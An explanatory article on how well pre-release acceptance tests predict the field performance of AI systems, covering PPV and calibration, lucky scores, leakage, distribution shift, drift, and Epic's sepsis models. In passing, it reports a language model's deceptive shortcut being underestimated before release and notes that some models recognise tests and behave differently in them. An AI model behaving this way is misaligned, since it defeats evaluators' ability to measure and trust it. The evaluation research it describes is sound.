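# How well pre-release acceptance criteria for AI systems predict performance in the field

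## What is an acceptance criterion, and what does it have to predict?

An acceptance criterion for an AI system consists of a metric, a test procedure and a pass mark that the system must meet before it is released for ordinary use. Makers of medical devices, hospitals, car companies and chatbot developers apply these criteria, some because a regulator requires it and others by their own policy. The metric is the quantity being measured, such as the share of cancers a scanner finds. The test procedure specifies the data and the method of measurement. The pass mark is the value the metric must reach or beat for the system to be released. Field performance is what the system does in ordinary use and what results from it. The test-field gap is the difference between a metric measured before release and either the same metric in use or the quantity it was meant to predict.

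Suppose a company builds a device that reads a heart trace and flags people who may have a certain heart disease. The company decides in advance that the device must flag at least 85% of patients who have the disease and correctly clear at least 85% of those who don't. It tests the device on 1,000 patients at a specialist clinic, where one in five has the disease. The device scores 90% on both measures and goes on sale to general practitioners, among whose patients only one in fifty has the disease. Within months, the doctors notice that about five out of six people the device flags are healthy, and some stop acting on the alerts. The company tested the device honestly and measured correctly, and the device still catches 90% of cases.

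The criterion had a metric, test data and a pass mark. It also rested on an unwritten claim that a general practitioner could act on an alert. The clinic test gave good evidence for a narrower claim, that the device separates sick from healthy among patients like the clinic's. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) makes the same distinction for automated judges, which are AI programs that grade the output of clinical AI. A judge's agreement with clinicians supports a claim about cases like those tested. Using the judge's scores to decide which version of a system runs relies on a different claim, which needs its own evidence.

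Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, identify four choices in setting an acceptance criterion: which metrics to use, how to weigh them against each other, how to measure them, and where to set the threshold. All four involve judgements about which errors matter. The researchers argue that a program that replaces a dermatologist's skin checks would have to beat the dermatologist, while one that adds to a family doctor's visit could meet a lower standard. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, would name the outcome before choosing any metric. In their example, a rail company wants AI to rank job applicants, and its managers want to know whether the tool saves staff time or creates rework, which a score for the model alone cannot show.

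### The metrics, on one table

The invented device gives every patient a risk score and flags anyone who scores 30% or more. To keep the arithmetic short, let it use only four scores. These are the results at the clinic:

| Risk score | Patients with the disease | Patients without it | Share with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 153 | 17 | 90% |
| 30% | 27 | 63 | 30% |
| 10% | 14 | 126 | 10% |
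| 1% | 6 | 594 | 1% |
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the device flags, which is 180 of 200 (153 + 27), or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, which is 720 of 800 (126 + 594), also 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are true cases. The device flags 260 patients and 180 of them are true cases, so the PPV is 69%.

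AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, not on the cut-off. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is 0.95 over all 160,000 possible pairs in the table.

Scores are calibrated if they match the observed rates, so that 30% of the patients who score 30% have the disease. The last column shows that all four scores were calibrated at the clinic.

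Plain accuracy is the share of all patients whom the device classifies correctly. It is the metric most people think of, and often the least informative. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues open with a skin-cancer app advertised as "99.8%" accurate, but melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that never reported it could score about as well. In the example's surgeries, a device that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate.

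Now move the device to general practice and assume that its sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%. Among 10,000 patients, 200 have the disease and the device flags 180 of them, the same as before. But 9,800 do not have it, and the device wrongly flags a tenth of those, which makes 980. Of 1,160 alerts, 180 are right. The PPV has gone from 69% to 15.5%. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the general formula, in which prevalence means the share of people who have the disease:

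PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

With a prevalence of 2%, that is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098).

The scores are also poorly calibrated at the surgery. If patients with and without the disease are spread over the four scores as they were at the clinic, only 42% of the surgery patients who score 90% are ill. The scores add up to about 790 expected cases, but there are only 200. AUROC stays at 0.95 because the order of the scores has not changed.

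The assumption that sensitivity and specificity are fixed may not hold, although Monaghan and colleagues treat them as stable for practical purposes. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed an association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point that prevalence rose. If that trend were linear across the 18-point difference in prevalence between the clinic and the surgery, specificity in the surgery would be between 92% and 99%, and the PPV would be between 18% and 65%, assuming sensitivity stayed the same. The 15.5% figure therefore depends on the assumption of fixed sensitivity and specificity, and a company that wanted to know the real figure would have to measure it.

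### The pass mark and the alert threshold

The device's alert threshold, which is set inside the model, is the score of 30% at which it flags a patient. The pass mark of 85% is part of the company's release procedure and is used to decide which devices pass. People often call both "the threshold". This confusion is harmful because moving the alert threshold can change whether a system passes.

Raising the invented device's alert threshold to 90% reduces the number of clinic patients it flags from 260 to 170. Specificity rises to 98%, but sensitivity drops to 76.5%, and the same model fails a criterion it passed at the lower threshold. In the surgery, 42% of its alerts would be correct. Doctors might well prefer this version, though it would miss 47 of every 200 cases, compared with 20 for the approved version.

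The sensitivity and specificity of real tests also depend on the cut-off. Monaghan and colleagues use data on 2,162 men to show how a marker for prostate cancer performs at different cut-offs. At 0.08 units, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 16%; at 0.15 units, they were 72% and 57%. A report that gives sensitivity without the alert threshold, or for a threshold that users will change, is of little use for predicting performance in the field.

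The right alert threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who offer the more extensive operation at a risk of 10% or more accept up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer. Clinicians from several countries put the reasonable range for this threshold at 5% to 40%. AUROC doesn't account for these harms, so Van Calster and colleagues hold that there is no AUROC above which a model can be called useful. This is a problem for any acceptance criterion that consists of a minimum AUROC, because the number in a criterion has to correspond to something in the field.

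### Ranking, direction and level

Asking whether a test predicts performance in the field combines three questions of unequal difficulty. One is whether the system that does better on the test also does better in use (ranking). Another is whether a given failure will become more or less common when a new version replaces an old one (direction). The hardest is how often the failure will happen (level).

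A test can give the right ranking of two systems but badly wrong levels of performance whenever the move to the field distorts both systems' results in the same way. If the invented device had a competitor with 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity, their PPVs would be 69% and 57% at the clinic but 15.5% and 10% in the surgery. The invented device would still be better, but both would fall far short of their test results. Van Calster and colleagues show in a thought experiment that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though women at very high risk would then be steered away from the major operation. The actual model had a mild form of this problem. In 894 women whose data were not used to build it, its AUROC was 0.91, but 23% more of them had cancer than its probabilities implied.

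Ranking devices by test score can also mislead if the test measures something different from what matters in the field. A third device with 75% sensitivity and 97% specificity averages 86% on the two metrics, below the original's 90%. But in the surgery 34% of its alerts are correct, more than twice the original's share. Which device is better there depends on whether missed cases or false alarms do more harm, which is why Holmes and colleagues want the outcome specified first.

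Language-model developers face the same grades of difficulty. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests a method used at OpenAI, in which an unreleased model responds to real past conversations and graders count its misbehaviour. The paper separately scores whether the method predicts the direction of change in a failure's frequency and the level of that frequency, and calls the second "the most ambitious measure of success". Among failures whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold and for which two methods could be compared, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time. An older test, built from prompts that had caused earlier models to fail, was right 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The simulation's largest error in level for one model, GPT-5.4, was 21-fold. It forecast 1.7 cases of a certain deceptive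 shortcut per 100,000, and the rate in actual use was 35.2.

Release decisions vary in how much of this they need. A hospital choosing between two products needs only a good ranking. A developer whose rule is "no worse than the last version" needs the direction of change. A hospital that must budget for follow-up scans needs the level of performance, as does anyone whose pass mark is an absolute number, such as a ceiling on harmful answers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that machine-learning research mostly compares models with one another, whereas high-risk uses require judging whether a model is fit for one application. Much of the available test evidence is therefore best suited to ranking, but many pass marks depend on level.

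### What the field can and cannot show

Comparing a test with field performance requires more than a count of incidents. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) say that a usable field outcome needs a definition of the event, a denominator such as miles driven or patients seen, and a statement of the conditions to which the figure applies. Their main case is self-driving cars, where US crash reports list incidents without the mileage needed to calculate rates. A company with more cars on the road can report more crashes even if each car is safer.

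Even a careful observer cannot see some outcomes. In the surgery, doctors send flagged patients for a scan and send the others home. The scans can be used to calculate the device's PPV but not its sensitivity, because nobody scans the patients it missed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that it arises because the data for judging a new decision system come from the decisions of the system it is meant to improve.

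Release decisions create the same blind spot for whole systems. A system that fails its acceptance criterion never reaches users, so its test score can't be compared with field performance. For instance, Williams and colleagues can check their forecasts only for models that OpenAI releases. Nearly everything known about the gap between test and field performance therefore concerns systems that passed some acceptance criterion.

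A test can seem much less predictive when only the people who passed it are studied, as an experiment that would be hard to repeat with AI showed. During the Second World War, the Aviation Psychology Program of the US Army Air Forces gave would-be pilots a battery of tests and combined the results into an aptitude score from 1 to 9. Normally only men with good scores went on to flight school. From late 1943 to early 1944, however, the program let about 1,000 men start pilot training whatever their scores, and mixed them with the regular cadets so that they could not be told apart. Across the whole group, the aptitude score had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Among the men who would have met the stricter entry standard in force at the end of the war, the correlation was 0.18. For a test of mechanical principles, the correlation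 fell from 0.44 to 0.03.

The stricter standard would have excluded about 87% of the group, so the remaining sample was small and the exact figures are uncertain. The psychologists put weight only on the size of the drop. The score was useful mainly for keeping out men who were likely to fail, but an analyst who had seen only the qualified men would have concluded that it was nearly worthless. A weak relation between test scores and field results among released AI systems could likewise mean that the test kept out systems that were likely to fail. It could equally well mean that the test never separated good systems from bad. Formulas for correcting correlations for this kind of selection have existed since 1903, and the program used them. They assume that the relation between score and success remains linear below the cut-off, and hardly anyone has the data to check this for AI systems that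 failed their tests.

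## Why do systems often do worse in use than in the tests they passed?

A test score depends partly on the system's quality and partly on which cases happened to be in the test. A developer who releases the highest-scoring systems therefore selects for luck as well as quality, and the luck does not carry over into use. As a result, released systems will on average do worse in use than in their tests, even if the field matches the test exactly. The other causes involve flaws in the test or differences between the test and the field, and most leave a recognisable pattern in the results.

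### Lucky scores

Suppose a developer has trained many candidate systems. Their true quality, meaning the accuracy each would show on an unlimited supply of test cases, has an average of m and a variance of t². Each candidate's score is its true quality plus noise, which averages zero, has variance s² and is unrelated to quality. The scores then have variance t² + s², and the share of it that comes from real differences in quality is

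r = t² / (t² + s²)

This share is also the slope of the best straight-line prediction of quality from score. The slope of such a line is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the score. The covariance is t², because the noise is unrelated to quality. So a candidate with a known score has

expected true quality = m + r × (score − m)

Let m be 0.80 and let t and s both be 0.03, which is roughly the noise of a test with 180 cases. Then r is 0.5, and a candidate that scores 0.88 has an expected true quality of 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.84. On average, half of such a candidate's lead over the average candidate is luck. If the pass mark was 0.85 and both quality and noise follow bell curves, the chance that this candidate's true quality is below the pass mark is about two in three, even though it scored three points above it.

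Smith and Winkler (2006) proved in *The Optimizer's Curse* that, for decisions of every kind, the chosen option does worse than estimated on average, even if every estimate was unbiased before the choice. This is a form of regression to the mean, which Francis Galton first described after noticing that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves. The developer's mistake is taking the chosen system's estimate at face value, as Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), rather than choosing that system.

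A developer can estimate the formula's m and t from past candidates' scores. If those scores had a standard deviation of 0.042 and the test noise is 0.03, then t is the square root of 0.042² − 0.03², or about 0.03. The estimates are less reliable for a new kind of system, because past candidates may not be a fair guide to it.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) tested a version of the formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the highest-scoring rewrite. When each rewrite was scored on 16 questions, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead over the average rewrite was real, depending on the setting. Across all settings and test sizes, the formula's predictions of this share were off by an average of 6 percentage points.

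A test score was probably lucky if the system does worse on new cases from the same source and no particular group or site accounts for the drop.

### Trying again until it passes

A fixed pass mark gives little protection if a developer can keep submitting. With the same noise of 0.03 and a pass mark of 0.85, a system whose true quality is 0.80 has about a 5% chance of passing on one attempt. If the developer submits ten variants that are no better, and their test errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 39%. With thirty variants it is 77%. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook calculation that the best-scoring of three equal options overshoots its true value by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the best of thirty by about two. Here that means the best of thirty variants will score about 0.86 on average. Real variants of one system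 share many of their errors, so the chance that at least one passes rises more slowly than this.

Feedback makes the problem worse, because the developer can use each score to design the next submission. In an extreme case, someone submits 500 files of random yes-or-no answers to a 1,000-question test, keeps the files that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each question. The combined file will score about 65% on that test and 50% on any other. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed that the error of an ordinary competition leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. It proposed reporting a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best. It also found little overfitting in the real contest it examined, so repeated submission doesn't always do this much damage.

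A fresh test set removes the bias because its noise didn't affect which candidate was chosen. In the earlier example, the candidate that scored 0.88 would score 0.84 on average in a second test. The developer has to report that second score even if it is bad, because running a third test in response would start the selection again. Hu and Tang found that scoring the initial and current instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

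The US Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance for software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans, *Clinical Performance Assessment*, discourages makers from testing a retrained system on old test cases. The agency advises makers who do reuse cases to limit how often they use each one, keep the cases away from the software's developers, and report results separately for reused and new cases. A system that does clearly better on the reused cases has probably been tuned to them.

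### Test data that leaked into training

Leakage gives a system help in the test that it won't have in use. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) defines it as a spurious link between a model's inputs and the answer, created by the way researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Kapoor and Narayanan found 20 papers documenting errors in machine-learning research across 17 fields. All 20 reported leakage, and the errors affected 329 studies.

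Suppose a lender trains a model on old customer files to predict who will default, and one of the inputs is the number of reminder letters sent. Defaulters have several letters on file because the lender wrote to them after they missed payments. The model scores very well on other old files but is nearly useless for new applicants, who have no letters yet. The signs of this problem are a score that seems too good for the task, one input that accounts for most of that score, and a sharp drop when the developer limits the model to information available on the day of the decision.

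When information leaks into a language model's training data, it is usually the test itself, because developers train on text from the web, where people post test questions and discuss the answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that a filter that looks for exact copies can miss the same questions in paraphrases, translations and teaching materials. Some of the models examined in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) could reproduce whole test questions and their reference answers without being shown them. Giving those questions no credit lowered some models' scores substantially and changed the models' ranking. That correction probably goes too far, since a model might have answered some of the leaked questions correctly anyway. It is fairer to compare scores on the old questions with scores on new ones of equal difficulty, because only models that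 had seen the old questions will do worse on the new ones.

### Different cases, equipment and definitions

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) divides distribution shifts into three types. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for a given input does not. In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, as it did when the heart device moved from the clinic to general practice. In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes.

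A covariate shift, such as a change in the mix of cases, can lower accuracy even when the system handles each kind of case as well as before. Suppose a program for sorting insurance claims gets 95% of car claims right and 80% of home claims. It scores 92% on a test set that is four-fifths car claims, but only 84.5% in an office where 70% of claims are for homes. If the change in mix is the only cause, accuracy within each group will match the test. The developer can check this by reweighting the test results by the office's mix of claims. If that gives the office's figure, the mix explains the whole gap. If accuracy has also fallen within the groups, something else is wrong. Two models that tied on the test may differ in how much accuracy they lose within groups, because they can rely on different features of the input.

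New equipment changes the inputs even when the people stay the same. The clinic's heart monitor might record fine detail that a cheaper monitor in the surgery smooths away, and the device may have learned to depend on that detail. If so, surgeries with the better monitor will get results like the clinic's. Recording the same patients on both monitors and comparing their risk scores would test this directly.

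Outcomes may also be recorded differently in the field than in the test. At the clinic, a specialist confirmed each case with an ultrasound scan, but a general practice's records might include only two-thirds of true cases. In the general-practice example, 180 of the 1,160 alerts were right, but only 120 of those 180 patients would have the disease on their record. The PPV would appear to be 10% instead of 15.5%, though the device had not changed. An evaluator can detect this by applying the test's definition to a sample of field cases and seeing whether the gap between test and field results shrinks. A changed definition can also be a real concept shift. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a patient with the same measurements gets a different label under new clinical guidelines.

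Test builders often leave out difficult cases, such as blurred images or patients on whom experts disagree, because nobody is sure of the right answer. If a system gets 95% of clear cases and 60% of doubtful ones right, and a tenth of real cases are doubtful, it will score 95% on a test without doubtful cases but 91.5% in the field. Its errors in use will be concentrated in the kinds of case that the test contained few of. Counting the cases excluded from the test gives advance warning of this. Conversely, the FDA lets makers add hard cases to a test, and a system tested that way may do better in use than its score suggests.

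### People who respond to the output

A prediction can change the thing it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), named for this effect, traces the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the activity it forecast and so invalidate itself.

A hospital model might flag patients who are likely to fall. In a test on old records, 40% of flagged patients fell. In use, nurses pay extra attention to flagged patients and halve their risk, so only 20% fall. The PPV (the share of flagged patients who fall) has dropped by half because the flags helped nurses prevent falls. If the nurses prevented every fall, the PPV would be zero. One way to check for this cause is to run the model for a few weeks before nurses can see its output, so that nobody acts on the flags. If 40% of flagged patients still fall, the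 model's predictions are sound.

Retraining can then cause harm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which predictions change the data used to train the next model. In the hospital's new data, patients of the flagged kind would fall half as often as they used to. A model trained on that data without a record of the nurses' extra help would give those patients lower risk scores. Some would lose that help, and falls would rise again.

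The effect can also make a system's predictions look better than they were. For example, a lender that charges higher interest to customers it considers risky may cause some of the defaults it predicted. Some people also change their behaviour on purpose in response to a system. Spammers learn what a filter catches and reword their messages to get past it, which lowers the filter's accuracy. Some language models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

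In reply to Morgenstern's argument, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, some forecast will match the outcome it causes as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app predicts delays, so that the journey takes 60 minutes minus half the forecast. A forecast of 60 minutes produces a 30-minute journey, but a forecast of 40 minutes is correct. Testing on old journeys could not reveal that number, because the drivers on them were not reacting to the app.

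### Changes after release

Drift is a change over time in the data a released system receives, or in the relation between that data and the outcome. A UK regulator's expert group lists new technology that measures more accurately and changes in a population's age or diet as causes in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (2026). A system affected by drift does about as well as expected at first and gets worse later, whereas most other causes of poor performance in use are present from the first day. A sudden drop often coincides with an event that can be dated, such as the arrival of a new laboratory machine, but Guan and colleagues warn that a slow decline can go unnoticed without continuous monitoring. They also note that calibration can drift while AUROC holds steady, so a hospital that tracks only AUROC can miss the problem.

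The system itself may also change. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a rule that approves an update if it improves either sensitivity or specificity and lowers neither by more than 5 points from the current version. Each update they tested lowered one metric by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the metric that fell alternated. Each update meets the rule, but every two updates lower both metrics by 1.25 points, so twenty in a row would lower both by 12.5. Feng and colleagues call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. They controlled it by comparing each update with all previously approved versions and limiting the errors that build up over repeated tests.

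### What a larger test can cure

A larger test from the same source reduces noise. With four times as many cases, s falls from 0.03 to 0.015 and r rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so a score of 0.88 implies an expected quality of 0.864. With a hundred times as many cases, the same score implies 0.879. Reusing a larger test also inflates scores less. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the final score on a reused set of 16 questions overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points for a set of 256.

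More cases do little about the other causes, which need different cases or a different kind of test:

| Cause | More cases from the same source | New cases from the same source, used once | Cases from the place of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky scores | Reduce it | Remove it | Remove it, if used once |
| Leaked test questions | No help | Remove it, if written after training | Remove it, if the model has not seen them |
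| Inputs recorded too late | No help | No help | Remove it, if recorded before the outcome |
| Different mix | Help to measure small groups | Same | Remove it |
| Different equipment | No help | No help | Remove it |
| Different definition | No help | No help | Remove it, if testers use the field's definition |
| Difficult cases left out | No help | No help | Remove it, if testers exclude nobody |
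| Responses to the output | No help | No help | Reveal it only if people act on the output |
| Later changes | No help | No help | Show only the present state |

A developer can use these differences to estimate how much of the gap between test and field performance comes from each group of causes. If a system scored 0.88 in its release test, 0.84 on new cases from the same source and 0.78 in use, then luck, reuse and leaked questions account for about 4 points, and the remaining 6 come from causes that the original source could not reveal. Adding cases from that source would make the test score more precise but would not close the 6-point gap. With 18,000 claims in the same proportions, the insurance program's test would give 92% with a margin of error of 0.4 points, and the program would still score 84.5% in the office.

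## Do hospital prediction models reach the accuracy their vendor reported?

Outside researchers can measure a vendor's test-field gap by repeating its test in working hospitals. They have done this many times for Epic Systems, an American company that supplies about 41% of the US market for hospital inpatient records. Epic trains prediction models on data from a few hospitals, offers them to its customers, and states an AUROC for most of them. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined 22 external validation studies covering more than 2.3 million patients:

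| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUROC | Pooled outside AUROC | Range of outside results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 (11 results) |
| Death, to prompt end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 (3) |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 (2) |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 (7) |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 (15) |

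Every pooled figure is lower than the one Epic reported. The gap is trivial for deterioration but large for sepsis, end-of-life care and missed appointments. A sixth tool, which predicts deaths in intensive care, scored 0.89 in its only outside test, compared with Epic's 0.90. Hospitals may be less likely to publish disappointing results, so the true gaps could be larger.

The choice of patients explains some of the shortfall. Ranking patients by risk is harder when their risks are similar, and several studies covered only one kind of patient. Two of the three end-of-life studies included only cancer patients and found AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71. The third covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over and found 0.82, which roughly halves the gap. For readmission, Patel and colleagues had serious concerns about three studies: one from Switzerland, one of cancer patients, and one of patients receiving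 antibiotics by drip outside hospital. The other four results average 0.73, the same as Epic's figure. But a narrow choice of patients can't explain the gaps for sepsis and missed appointments. All 11 sepsis results came from general inpatients, and the missed-appointments model did worse among general outpatients than among people with HIV.

Accuracy also varied widely between sites, so a hospital needs the range as well as the average to know what to expect. I², which estimates how much of the variation in results reflects real differences rather than chance, was at least 93% for all five tools. But I² tends to be high when studies are this large, because chance contributes little to the variation, so the ranges in the table are more informative. The deterioration model's average almost matches Epic's figure, but its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in a single group,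 Yale New Haven.

### The first sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. The Epic Sepsis Model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerts staff when the score reaches the hospital's threshold. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged a third of the sepsis cases. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

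The model also performed below Epic's reported range at nine other hospitals, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72, according to *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023). The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of stays involved sepsis, and 0.72 at the two with the least sepsis (4.0% and 4.8% of stays). One likely reason is that very sick patients show many of the signs of sepsis whether or not they have it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for the model's second version,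 whose AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, given its definition. Dutta and colleagues note that a test elsewhere, using diagnosis codes to identify sepsis, found an AUROC of 0.83, which is at the top of Epic's range.

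The timing matters because the first version used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the score rises, and the model then "predicts" something the doctor already believes. This is the same kind of leakage as the lender's reminder letters in the previous section. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect on 77,582 stays at Michigan by changing only which scores they counted:

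| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, signs of treatment such as orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. An alert is most useful before any of these signs appear, and the model did no better than chance in that period.

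Leakage probably wasn't the only cause of the drop, because less information is available for earlier predictions. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. As a rough guess, more than half of the Epic model's loss came from predicting earlier and the rest from its reliance on orders.

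Epic responded to this study by pointing to publications on the model's benefits for patients, Becker's Hospital Review reported. A model with a poor AUROC could still help, for instance by making staff more alert to sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found one study that suggested such a benefit. The odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after the alerts began. But the study compared patients from before and after the alerts began, and identified them from billing codes. If staff had started to record milder cases as sepsis, the death rate would have fallen without any improvement in care.

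### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. Epic trained and tested it on Sepsis-3, a research definition that requires both a suspected infection and a measured decline in organ function. Hospitals can fine-tune it on records of their own past patients. In Epic's tests at three sites, the AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.86.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, collected the new version's live predictions for 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, starting when each system switched to it. They set the alert threshold separately for each system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

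| Health system | AUROC | Visits with sepsis | Alert threshold | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Here the vendor's test predicted AUROC well. All four systems had an AUROC of at least 0.80, as a hospital relying on Epic's figures could have expected. Epic's range was too narrow to predict the exact level, since the worst result was 0.01 below it and two others were above it.

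The new version also beat the old one at every site, but by less than a comparison with the pooled 0.65 suggests. When Wong and colleagues measured the old version at the same four systems and in the same way, its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version depends less on doctors having already acted. Its AUROC is still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the calculation includes only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

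Live alerts could have inflated these results. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which count as evidence of infection under Sepsis-3. But Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, and the four systems had already been using alerts from the old version. Two tests in which clinicians never saw the scores are also reassuring. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reported 0.86 at three other hospitals in the area.

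All four hospital systems in the large study had fine-tuned the model, as had Mass General Brigham, so their results don't show how well an untuned copy would do. Dutta and colleagues think local training may explain why the second version kept its accuracy in outside tests when the first did not. But Tuttle and colleagues used an untuned copy and still got 0.86. Another plausible reason is that Epic's test and the outside tests now used the same definition of sepsis. Only one hospital group tested an untuned copy, which is too few to tell how much each change contributed.

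### Alerts that differ from hospital to hospital

Although the AUROC forecasts were accurate, the same alert threshold would have performed differently across the four systems. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. Tuttle and colleagues report that Epic suggests starting with a threshold of 25. At that setting, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, while the other three systems would have caught more than 60% but had more false alarms than at their 60% thresholds.

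PPV varied twofold across hospitals even though sensitivity was the same. Michigan had almost seven false alarms for each true one, and Oregon had about three. Dutta and colleagues report that Epic's own figure for PPV at 60% sensitivity was 14% to 20%, which roughly matched the middle of the range but did not reliably predict PPV at any one hospital.

PPV differed among the four hospitals because of how common sepsis was and how many patients without sepsis the model flagged. MetroHealth had the best AUROC and specificity, but its PPV was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If Oregon had MetroHealth's sepsis rate and kept its own sensitivity and specificity, its PPV would be about 8% instead of 26%. Michigan and Emory had similar sepsis rates, but the model flagged 17% of patients without sepsis at Michigan and 6% at Emory. Emory's PPV was nearly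 double Michigan's, although their AUROCs differed by only 0.08.

The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some sepsis patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour of a visit unless a blood count was available, because those scores are unreliable. They therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the system, with the highest share at Michigan. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% there means catching about 42% of all cases.

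### Counting patients or counting predictions

The figures in the table count each visit once, but staff deal with alerts one at a time. Suppose a patient's score is above the alert threshold at ten hourly checks on Monday, drops, and rises above it again at four checks on Wednesday, shortly before sepsis begins. The table would count this visit as one success. If each alert is counted separately, and is correct only when sepsis begins within eight hours, the same visit has four correct alerts and ten false ones.

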